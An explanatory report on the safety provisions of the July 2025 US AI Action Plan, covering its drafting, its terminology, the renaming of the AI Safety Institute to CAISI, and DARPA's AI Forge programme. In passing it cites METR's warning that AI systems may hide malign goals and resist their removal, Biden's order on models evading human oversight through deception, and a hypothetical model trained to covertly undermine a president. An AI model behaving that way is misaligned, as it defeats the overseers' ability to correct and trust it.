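# Safety provisions in the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

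## What was the AI Action Plan, and how did safety work come to be in it?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the second Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence. It came out on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They argue that the United States must dominate AI because whichever country has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

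The AI Action Plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, scientific research and the spread of AI through business, government and the armed forces. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, the electricity to run them, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third covers diplomacy and security, which mostly means selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from rivals and watching for threats. All three pillars include provisions meant to find or reduce harm from AI. The first pillar includes research on how models work and how to test them, the second includes preparation for AI failures, and the third includes biosecurity and government testing of the most capable models for weapons and hacking risks.

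### A list of recommendations

The plan has thirty headed sections. Each opens with a short argument and then lists "Recommended Policy Actions", usually naming the agency that should lead. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted the plan, said in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it is a strong recommendation but has no "shalls" in it. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, called the plan's contents "nonbinding policy goals".

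So publishing the plan changed no law, provided no new money and gave AI developers no new duties. Ball and his colleagues wrote the actions so that agencies could take them with their existing powers and budgets. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Navigating AI Policy* (2025), a podcast of the legal site Lawfare, Ball said the White House was not explicitly advocating any reallocation of agency budgets. A few bullets do open with words like "Require" or "Mandate", including one recommending that federally funded research institutions use only synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers. But even these impose no obligation until an agency writes the rule or the grant condition.

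Counts of the plan's recommendations differ. The White House advertised "over 90" actions, as ExecutiveGov's *White House Issues AI Action Plan* reported, and Ball uses the same figure. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of progress up to 27 August 2026 by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, gives 103. It does not explain its method, but the plan has exactly 103 bullet points, with 58 under the first pillar, 29 under the second and 16 under the third. One bullet, on building national security evaluations, appears word for word in both the frontier models and biosecurity sections, so only 102 are distinct. Some bullets combine two or three tasks and others overlap, so a higher or lower total is also defensible. "Over 90" is consistent with the audit's count, and the difference matters only when someone quotes a percentage of the plan as done.

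Trump signed binding executive orders to accompany the plan, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and political bias in the models the government buys. None of them dealt with interpretability, frontier model testing or biosecurity. Ball told Statecraft that the provisions agencies implement in executive orders are the ones with deadlines. The plan's safety recommendations have no deadlines, so whether agencies carried them out depended on how much they wanted to and how closely the White House followed up.

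### Five technical terms

The safety passages depend on five terms, and the plan comes close to defining only one of them, "evaluation". A "model" here is a trained AI program. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text or code in response to a request.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time | In July 2025, the strongest language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
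| Interpretability | Research into why a model produces a given output, including what happens inside it | Researchers trace which internal signals led a model to label a ship in a satellite photograph as hostile |
| AI control | Methods for keeping an AI system's behaviour within bounds that its operators set and can check | An AI agent may draft changes to a power company's software, but a separate monitor blocks any change that an engineer has not approved |
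| Adversarial robustness | A system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail | A model goes on refusing to explain how to grow a dangerous virus when a user dresses the request up as a scene from a novel |
| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold | Testers set a model fifty hacking exercises on a closed network and count how many it completes |

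An evaluation shows testers how a model behaved under the conditions of the test, for example that it completed thirty of the fifty exercises or refused all of them. It does not show them why, so they have limited grounds for predicting what the model will do in a situation they never tried. Interpretability researchers look for the cause, but their methods are much less mature. The AI Action Plan says that technologists often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes it hard to rely on AI in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

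### From one executive order to another

The federal government was already doing much of this work before Trump returned to office. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI, on 30 October 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes it as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. Its strongest clause used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry, to require developers of the very largest models to report to the government on their training runs and safety test results.

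Most of the rest assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, had to write guidance on testing AI systems. OSTP had to produce a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and the White House budget office had to set rules for agencies' own use of AI. The Commerce Department also created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to work on testing. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it appears in the plan's safety recommendations more often than any other agency. Biden's order covered discrimination and civil rights as well as weapons risks, and some of the people who later wrote its replacement objected to that combination.

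Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). That order refers to its predecessor as already "revoked", and the next day the law firm Akin, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), noted that the new order closely followed a separate rescission order. Many accounts treat the two acts as one. AI Law Wiki credits Executive Order 14179 with the revocation, and Ball did much the same in his Statecraft interview.

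Rescinding Biden's order ended its instructions, including the reporting duty on developers, but did not by itself undo what agencies had already built under them. Trump set up a review of that work in Executive Order 14179. The science adviser, the AI adviser and the national security adviser had to review every action taken under the old order and identify those that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and the rest could continue. The AI Safety Institute is the clearest example of what survived. Because it did, the people writing the new plan in the spring of 2025 could assign tasks to a working federal testing unit and did not have to propose a new one.

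The new policy was that the United States would sustain and enhance its AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump gave the same three advisers 180 days to submit a plan for this. The deadline was 22 July, the day before the White House released the plan. Under this mandate, a drafter who wanted to include a provision had to present it as serving dominance or one of the three purposes. Testing models for help with biological weapons fits easily under national security, but a general duty of care towards the public would have been much harder to justify on those grounds.

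### What the public asked for

OSTP invited comments on the future plan early in 2025 and received a little over 10,000, according to Ball's interviewer at Statecraft. Ball found a small number of them extremely useful, and singled out specific, practical ones on matters such as power supply for data centres. Others offered points of view he would never have considered, such as those of dairy farmers. He also told Frazier and colleagues that the White House turned down many good ideas from the comments to keep the plan short and focused.

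The submissions on safety came partly from specialist groups. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) is a good one to set beside the finished text, because METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, started from a more alarming premise than anything the White House went on to print. AI systems, METR wrote, will plausibly end up with unintended or malign goals, hide the fact and resist attempts to remove those goals. From this it drew a list of priority actions for the government:

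- work with leading American developers on their information security and internal controls;
- lead the creation of formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities;
- prepare interventions in the development and deployment of AI, in case circumstances come to warrant them, with mandatory reporting among the options.

The plan closely matches METR's first request, recommending that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with CAISI to help developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. It only partly matches the second. METR named two groups of capabilities. The first was direct threats, meaning cyber-offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second was capabilities that make the others more dangerous, which were working alone for long periods, automating AI research and subverting human control. The White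 House adopted the first group almost item for item but left the second off its list of things to test for. METR also wanted standards for developers to follow when measuring these capabilities, whereas in the plan CAISI evaluates the models "in partnership with" their developers. METR's third request has no counterpart, as one would expect in a document that places no duty on companies.

Interpretability had its own advocates. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy think tank, argued that even developers do not understand the inner workings of their models, and that this limits the models' use where the stakes are high. It quoted a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that reported in 2021, that leaders will not adopt systems that seem unreliable and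 operators will not trust them. The plan's case for interpretability research is nearly the same, including its emphasis on what the government stands to gain.

The Federation of American Scientists later wrote that the administration had adopted proposals similar to its own, though it had asked for more. The Federation wanted the government to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups, partly so that they could probe critical systems for weaknesses by attacking them. The White House plan instead calls for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the inclusion of interpretability in the next national research strategy, and a hackathon in which academics test AI systems. Its only change to the rules for buying language models concerns ideological bias.

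It is hard to tell how far any of these groups influenced the text. A group of interpretability researchers from Northeastern University, MIT, the start-up Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce also answered the consultation. Their submission, Bau and McGrath's *AI Action Plan RFI*, has a notice on its first page that the government may reuse the contents "without attribution". A drafter could have taken a whole argument from a submission without crediting it, but could equally have reached it independently, since the claim that opaque models are hard to trust was common in the field by 2025.

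There was lobbying in the other direction too. In a talk three months before the plan appeared, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that companies such as DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft were working against regulation in Washington. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025), he accuses them of dwelling on minor issues, presenting regulation as surrender to China and pressing for federal law to override state law. Brakel opposes these companies, and his account is partisan. But if he is even partly right, a plan that includes research and voluntary testing but imposes no obligations is close to what the industry could comfortably accept.

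### What the drafters have said

The main witness, Dean Ball, joined OSTP in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He told Frazier and colleagues that a first draft was complete by the end of April or early May. That was possible because, as he told Statecraft, he had done most of his research before he entered government.

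Ball was in charge of the draft for most of the process and, by his account, decided the wording when two agencies wanted incompatible language. Partly for fear of leaks, he didn't circulate the whole document for comment. Each agency got only the sections that named it or touched its interests, though an agency named in a single bullet saw the whole section. Ball estimated that this amounted to between 20 and 40 simultaneous negotiations over about two and a half months. Offices within the White House saw the full text about a month before publication.

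If Ball kept to that rule, then the Defense Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department all had the chance to object to the interpretability section, and none of them stopped it. Ball said that some items that outsiders would expect to be contentious went through easily because the agency concerned also wanted them. He gave no examples, so we can only guess that the safety items were among them. He also said that everything he cared about deeply and pushed for got in.

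Ball discussed the politics around the safety provisions with both Statecraft and Frazier and colleagues, but he did not directly tell either why the provisions are there. To Statecraft, he defended a thesis he had published before taking the job, that a Trump administration might be more receptive to AI safety concerns than a Democratic one. He argued that much of what worries safety advocates comes down to values and to keeping humans in control of AI, and that Republicans are "quite primed" to think in those terms. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was put off by the approach under Biden because, as he saw it, worry about biological weapons always came with worry about misinformation or about a model misgendering someone, and people with serious fears of catastrophe gave cover to those who wanted to build a political agenda into AI. He said this was part of the reason he had gone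 into AI policy.

In the same conversation, while discussing the executive order on political bias, Ball imagined a future model trained to undermine a sitting president so subtly that nobody could tell. The government would have a clear interest in knowing what goes on inside such a system and what values it has. A conservative complaint about biased chatbots thus leads to the problem that interpretability researchers work on. Ball did not say that this reasoning is how the research programme got into the plan.

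The three signatories gave brief reasons in their introduction. One of its principles is that the United States must keep its advanced technologies from being misused or stolen by "malicious actors" and must watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Their public statements at the launch focused on other subjects. In the White House (2025) press release, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable", and Sacks spoke of American workers and of avoiding "Orwellian uses" of AI.

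Ball's testimony has its own slant. He left on good terms, and in *Know Thyself*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he denied leaving over any policy disagreement. He spoke freely about his methods but declined to repeat what others had said in internal discussions. If there was a fight over the safety sections, he probably would not have mentioned it.

The best-supported inference is that the drafters kept the parts of Biden's agenda on weapons, hacking and unpredictable AI systems, and dropped those on bias and misinformation. The plan itself is good evidence for this, since one of its recommendations is that NIST delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, while others give NIST and CAISI more testing to do. The inference also fits Ball's personal views. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation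 with a strong interest in AI risk, he rated the chance of a model turning on humanity as low, though not zero, and called the risk of people misusing AI real. The plan's section on testing frontier models has the same emphasis.

Two simpler reasons could also partly explain why the plan included safety work. CAISI already existed and had staff, so it was easy to give it tasks. The ideas also had support in both parties. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, placed many of the provisions within an emerging bipartisan consensus, and the Institute for Law & AI praised the sections on interpretability and evaluation in particular. Both groups were judging the finished text from outside, and neither claims to know why its drafters included these provisions.

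## Which parts of the plan are about safety, and what did it call them?

About a quarter of the White House's AI Action Plan is about safety, meaning it aims to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems, whether from failure, misuse or behaviour their operators did not intend. On a fairly generous count, 27 of the 103 bullet points qualify, with 12 in the innovation pillar, 8 in infrastructure and 7 in diplomacy and security. The count includes both copies of a bullet that appears twice. These 27 bullets fall under nine headings, and the plan argues for each heading separately.

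| Page | Heading | Bullets | Main actions | Reason the drafters gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs | 3 | Research programme, place in the national research strategy, hackathon | Unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or where lives are at stake |
| 10 | AI Evaluations Ecosystem | 5 | Testing guidance for agencies, measurement research, regular meetings, testbeds, a consortium | Tests can define and measure reliability in regulated industries |
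| 12 | Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations | 1 | Help for developers against hackers and insiders | American AI companies face security risks |
| 12–13 | Combat Synthetic Media in the Legal System | 3 | Deepfake detection benchmark, rules of evidence | Fake evidence could deny people justice |
| 18 | Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity | 3 | Centre for sharing threat information, guidance for companies | AI in power grids and the like is itself open to attack |
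| 18 | Secure-By-Design AI Technologies | 2 | Defense Department toolkits, an intelligence standard on "AI Assurance" | The government must protect the AI it relies on from malicious inputs |
| 19 | Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response | 3 | Standards for response teams, revised federal playbooks | If systems fail, the damage to critical services should be small |
| 22 | Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models | 4 | Tests of American and foreign models, recruitment of researchers | American models give a preview of what adversaries will have |
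| 23 | Invest in Biosecurity | 3 | Screening of synthetic DNA orders, data sharing between suppliers | AI could open new routes to making harmful pathogens |

The count leaves out high-security data centres for the military (page 16), intelligence on foreign AI projects (page 6) and checks on Chinese models for propaganda (page 4), because these mostly serve to protect secrets or monitor rivals. Someone who thinks a stolen frontier model is itself a danger would add the data centres. A stricter reader might drop some of the evaluation items, because the testbeds are partly meant to help researchers "translate" new systems to the market.

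The plan's broadest safety promise is on page 2, where the signatories undertake to watch for unforeseen risks. No bullet explicitly gives any agency that job. The closest match is CAISI's testing of frontier models, which covers only national security risks. The plan doesn't make clear who should watch for unforeseen risks in other areas, such as medicine.

### The reasons given

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opened by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The AI Action Plan argues mostly from what the United States stands to gain.

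The plan's case for interpretability research is the clearest example. It argues that because frontier systems are opaque, research would let the country use them "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". A safety researcher and a general could both support that research. They might disagree if a model turned out to be too opaque to use at all, because the argument is for making AI usable and gives no guidance on when to hold it back.

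Evaluation similarly serves adoption. On page 5, the plan attributes the slow uptake of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Tests that measure reliability would presumably ease that distrust. The evaluations section also points towards regulation, saying that over time regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. None of its bullets carries this out, although one calls for guidance to help agencies test their own systems for compliance with the law.

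The argument is different for frontier models. America leads in AI, so foreign adversaries' models will probably soon be able to do whatever dangerous things American models can do today. On this view, testing whether an American model can help with nerve agents is partly a way to forecast foreign threats. This is a good reason to test, and a hawkish administration would find it hard to reject. But it is a weaker reason to demand that an American developer fix what the tests find, and it depends on the United States staying ahead.

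The passages on incidents and biosecurity are more openly about safety. America's AI Action Plan calls preparation for AI failures "prudent planning". It also says plainly that malicious actors might use AI to make pathogens, though only after a line about AI's "nearly limitless potential in biology". Both passages would have fitted into Biden's executive order on AI with few changes.

### Counting the words

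The plan never uses the term "AI safety". The word "safety" appears once, in "safety-critical" on page 18, and "safe" appears only in a footnote on page 3 that cites the title of Executive Order 14110. The plan names CAISI 17 times without mentioning that it used to be the AI Safety Institute. "National security" appears about twenty times, not counting footnotes.

Some other words from the field survive with changed meanings:

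- **Alignment.** AI researchers use this word for the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers or users intend. It appears three times in the plan, and only once about a model, on page 4, where CAISI is to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The other two uses concern workforce spending (page 17) and allies' export controls (page 21).
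- **Trustworthy.** This was one of the three adjectives in the title of Biden's order. Apart from the footnote that cites the title, the drafters used it once, on page 2, about AI systems being free from ideological bias.
- **Responsible AI.** The phrase survives on page 18, where the Defense Department is to "continue to refine" its Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits. These documents already existed under that name, which may be all there is to it.
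- **Red-teaming.** Biden's order defined this as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often by people who attack it. The word is missing from the plan, but the hackathon on page 10, which covers security vulnerabilities and "use control", is much the same activity.

Counting words is a poor guide to content, though. The single sentence with "safety-critical" in it is one of the most demanding in the document. It calls for all AI in such uses to be robust and resilient, and to carry instruments that detect when performance shifts and raise an alert about possible attacks. An engineer would recognise that as safety work whatever the heading. (The heading is "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity".)

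One change in terminology also dropped a danger that Biden's order had named. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", and its definition named three dangers: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequences. The plan refers instead to "frontier models" and doesn't define the term, which it doesn't need to do because it imposes no duties. It keeps the dangers from weapons and hacking and adds explosives to the list of weapons, but omits the evasion of human control.

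### Old names and new ones

Most of the plan's safety items have a recognisable precedent in Section 4 of Executive Order 14110, titled "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", or in the work of the AI Safety Institute.

| Under the old order or the institute | In the AI Action Plan | What stayed | What changed in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI's opacity and complexity", as a difficulty to navigate | Interpretability, control and robustness research | The view that models are opaque | A dedicated research programme, which Section 4 lacked |
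| Guidance and benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" | AI evaluations ecosystem | NIST's lead; testbeds with the Energy Department and NSF | Emphasis moves from capabilities that could cause harm to reliability and performance |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | The body and its work on measurement | "Safe and trustworthy" disappears from its purpose |
| Reports on dual-use foundation models; the institute's testing agreements | Evaluation of national security risks in frontier models | Tests for weapons and hacking risks, together with developers | No compulsory reports; more attention to foreign models |
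| Reports on how developers protect training runs and model weights | Protection of AI innovations | Concern about theft and sabotage | The government offers help and no longer demands information |
| Yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure | AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Homeland Security's central role | Companies and agencies exchange threat information; no yearly assessment or route to binding guidelines |
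| "AI assurance" for national security uses that affect people's rights or safety | "AI Assurance" and secure-by-design systems | Assurance work in defence and intelligence | The aim is to protect the system from hostile inputs |
| Incident response advice from an AI Safety and Security Board | AI incident response | Incidents as a federal concern | Specific changes to existing playbooks replace general advice |
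| "Procurement screening" of synthetic nucleic acids | Sequence screening and customer verification | A condition on federal research money | Enforcement beyond a supplier's own word; data sharing on suspicious customers |
| Labelling and detection of "synthetic content" | Synthetic media in the legal system | NIST's work on detecting fakes | Focus narrows from labelling content in general to evidence in court |

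The pattern is less tidy than a simple story of relabelling, or one of demolition, would suggest. The largest loss is of duties on companies. The old reporting duty extended to red-team tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Under Biden's order officials also had to work towards making safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. The plan has no equivalent to either. (Things that the drafters left out altogether, such as protections against discrimination, do not appear in the table.)

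The plan strengthened two items. Interpretability, previously mentioned only in passing, became a named programme. On biosecurity, the plan went further than Biden's order, which was already a sizeable step. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the government's earlier screening guidelines, issued in 2010 and updated in 2023, were not binding, and that the order made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding.

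Content can also come back after an administration has dropped it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409 on testing models' cyber capabilities includes tasks similar to some in Biden's order.

### From AISI to CAISI

The most visible name change, that of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), came seven weeks before the plan. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting AISI in a mass dismissal of probationary employees, who are recent hires with little job protection. Most of AISI's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. Vice President JD Vance had just said at the AI Action Summit in Paris, to which nobody from AISI was invited, that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain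 then announced that it would remove the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", but he did not say which standards he meant. The reporting duty on developers had lost its basis in January, and AISI researched and tested AI with Anthropic and OpenAI under signed agreements, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

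The rest of the statement is drier and tells us more. CAISI would stay inside NIST and act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick's department gave it six tasks:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems with other parts of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
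- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in adversaries' systems;
- develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and with OSTP;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of the country's technology, and help it dominate international AI standards.

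Agreements with developers and joint testing with other agencies continued from AISI. Two of the six tasks concern rivals' AI, so it was a priority. The international role changed most. When the Commerce Department set up AISI, NIST (2023) said the institute would work with organisations in allied countries to share best practices and align their testing. Under Lutnick, the emphasis moved to resisting foreign rules and winning the contest over standards.

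Lutnick also restricted CAISI's testing task slightly by telling it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable". It is much harder to demonstrate that a model would deceive its operators in some future situation than that it helps with a hacking exercise, so the word could easily lower the priority of testing for deception. The plan does not repeat the word and refers instead to risks that powerful systems "may pose" in the near future, which gives CAISI a bit more room to consider future risks.

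Elsewhere the two documents share whole phrases. The bullet on page 22 about adversaries' AI systems has nearly the same wording as two tasks in Lutnick's statement, including the list of things to assess. We can't tell who copied whom, because Dean Ball was already negotiating the plan's wording with agencies when the statement came out. But CAISI had already announced some of the jobs the White House gave it in July.

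Outsiders disagreed about what had happened. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign of support in both parties. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that July that the "one-letter shift is no accident". He saw a move away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competition. The list of tasks gives each of them something. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing of American models for weapons and hacking risks, and Carvao's fits the international role and the narrower idea of what counts as a risk. Neither could know in the summer of 2025 how CAISI would divide its time. (It changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation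 and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

### The consortium

AISI also had a consortium of outside organisations. The founding notice in the Federal Register (2023) gave the consortium's purpose as building a new science of measurement, with techniques and metrics to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. A bullet on page 10 of the plan repeats that sentence almost word for word, but the techniques and metrics now promote "the development of AI", with no mention of responsible use, safety, trustworthiness or the most advanced systems. The plan also calls the body the "NIST AI Consortium", although its name did not formally change until ten months later.

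NIST announced that change on 29 May 2026 and described the consortium's new measurement work as "mandated by" the AI Action Plan, although the plan is a set of recommendations. The consortium had begun with more than 280 member organisations. Existing members could stay without reapplying but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and NIST invited others to join. The consortium's stated focus became measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology.

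The six task groups look more like the old consortium than that description suggests. One works on ways to evaluate AI, one on a toolkit for assessing its risks and impacts, and another on draft standards for testing. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security from the consortium's earlier days. A group run with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts. The problems it is trying to solve include "misinformation", a word that the plan recommends deleting from NIST's risk management guide. NIST has since changed its membership page, which now describes the consortium's measurement work as supporting NIST's "super intelligence technologies".

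### Telling a new label from new content

One way to tell a relabelling from a change in content is to ask what an official who followed the old instruction would have to do differently under the new one. If she would only have to use a new name, the instruction has been relabelled. If she would have to test for other things, answer to other people or refuse something she used to accept, the content has changed, even if the name is the same. This test covers only instructions, so it would miss a case in which she kept the same orders but lost half her staff.

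When the White House published the plan in July 2025, the change to the consortium was almost entirely one of label. The official in charge of the consortium still had to convene its members and develop ways of measuring AI, and she could have gone on exactly as before. But she had lost the text she might have pointed to if someone had asked why the consortium was spending its time on safety. By June 2026 some of the substance had changed too. She had a wider remit that included promoting adoption, along with amended agreements and a new set of task groups. The earlier change of label made this later change easier to justify.

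The wording on DNA screening hardly changed between the two documents, but the plan is stricter. Under Biden's order, officials who award federal biology grants had to make sure that laboratories bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the government's screening framework, and they could accept a supplier's statement that it did. The plan calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". To follow that, officials would need some way of checking whether a supplier really screens its orders and customers, and a penalty for laboratories that buy from one that doesn't.

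## What did the plan ask for on interpretability, control and robustness, and what was done?

The AI Action Plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness is about half a page long. The White House (2025) argues that engineers often cannot explain what a model does, so they struggle to predict its behavior, which makes the model hard to use where lives are at stake. It says research on these problems would let the United States make fuller use of AI for national security.

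A model that nobody can explain is not necessarily hard to predict, because people can often predict things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects in many patients. Tests give similar knowledge of a language model, but in war an enemy has every reason to create conditions that nobody tested. The argument that unexplained models are hard to predict is therefore stronger for the armed forces than for a company that uses a model to sort invoices.

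The plan puts interpretability, control and robustness under one heading, but its reasoning mainly supports interpretability. It gives no separate reasons for studying control or robustness, although a model that engineers understand well might still be easy to trick, and they might keep a model within safe bounds without understanding it.

The claim that unpredictability holds back military use looks weaker in hindsight. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon is already adopting commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Much of that may be office work with little at stake. But if officials use opaque models anyway, the research has a purpose more urgent than the plan's: finding out how systems already in service might fail. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think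 tank, offered another reason for the research in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). He argued that defence and intelligence agencies can't just consume what the industry makes, and have a crucial role in showing developers there is demand for interpretable, controllable and robust systems.

The White House recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also recommended that the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan prioritise these subjects and that five federal bodies coordinate a hackathon with academic partners.

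### The strategic plan and the hackathon

Work on the strategic plan had begun before the Action Plan came out. On 29 April 2025, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 edition. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the office received 332 relevant responses, and the new edition would plan federal research for the next three to five years. In late June 2026, about thirteen months after the comment period closed, the 2023 edition was still the newest on NITRD's list.

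A separate White House strategy for AI may eventually cover some of the same ground. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* describes a broader technology strategy, under which OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed strategies for individual technologies. The AI strategy had not yet been released when the article was written.

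The White House also gave the three subjects priority separately from the plan. In September 2025 Russell Vought, the budget director, and Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* quotes the memo's four key areas for AI research: "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"; robustness, resilience and security against attack; new AI architectures; and more efficient techniques.

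Half of the memo's main list for AI research concerns safety, in much the same terms the Action Plan had used two months earlier. The memo set priorities for agencies' research spending in a single budget year, roughly as the strategic plan was supposed to do for several years, but it provided no funding.

Whether the hackathon took place is harder to establish. The plan assigned it to the Defense Department, the Energy Department, CAISI, Homeland Security and NSF, without putting any of them in charge or setting a date. The Wilson Center's August 2026 audit doesn't mention a hackathon, but it also omits DARPA's research programme, which certainly exists, so the omission is poor evidence that the hackathon didn't happen. The audit classes 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations as "not publicly verifiable", and that description fits the hackathon.

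### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched the research programme, called AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the plan. Its connection to the plan is unusually direct. The programme's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, reproduces the White House's recommendation in a footnote, and DARPA adds that it drew on conversations with the plan's authors.

DARPA had worked on related problems for years. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next, and lists "explanation and assurance" among the subjects of its programmes. A later initiative, AI Forward, focused on trustworthiness. DARPA also started a separate programme called CLARA in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) explains that CLARA aims to combine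 machine learning with automated reasoning, so that people can check a system's conclusions by logical proof. Some research of this kind would therefore probably have gone ahead without the Action Plan. The plan added a programme specifically on interpretability, control and robustness, involving CAISI and the leading AI companies.

The agenda came out of a DARPA workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on a list of research challenges. DARPA does not list any universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

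DARPA also gave a reason for public funding that the plan had left out. Military systems may have to act faster than people can supervise them, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. According to DARPA, companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. This argument is convincing for problems such as keeping secrets from crossing between classification levels. It is less convincing for resistance to manipulation, which any bank that lets AI handle payments would also want. Companies are not ignoring corrupted training data either, since Anthropic helped to carry out one of the best-known experiments on it.

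The report sets out fifteen challenges, five for each research area. Several concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, writing code or placing orders.

| Interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and defer to people | Withstand corrupted training data |
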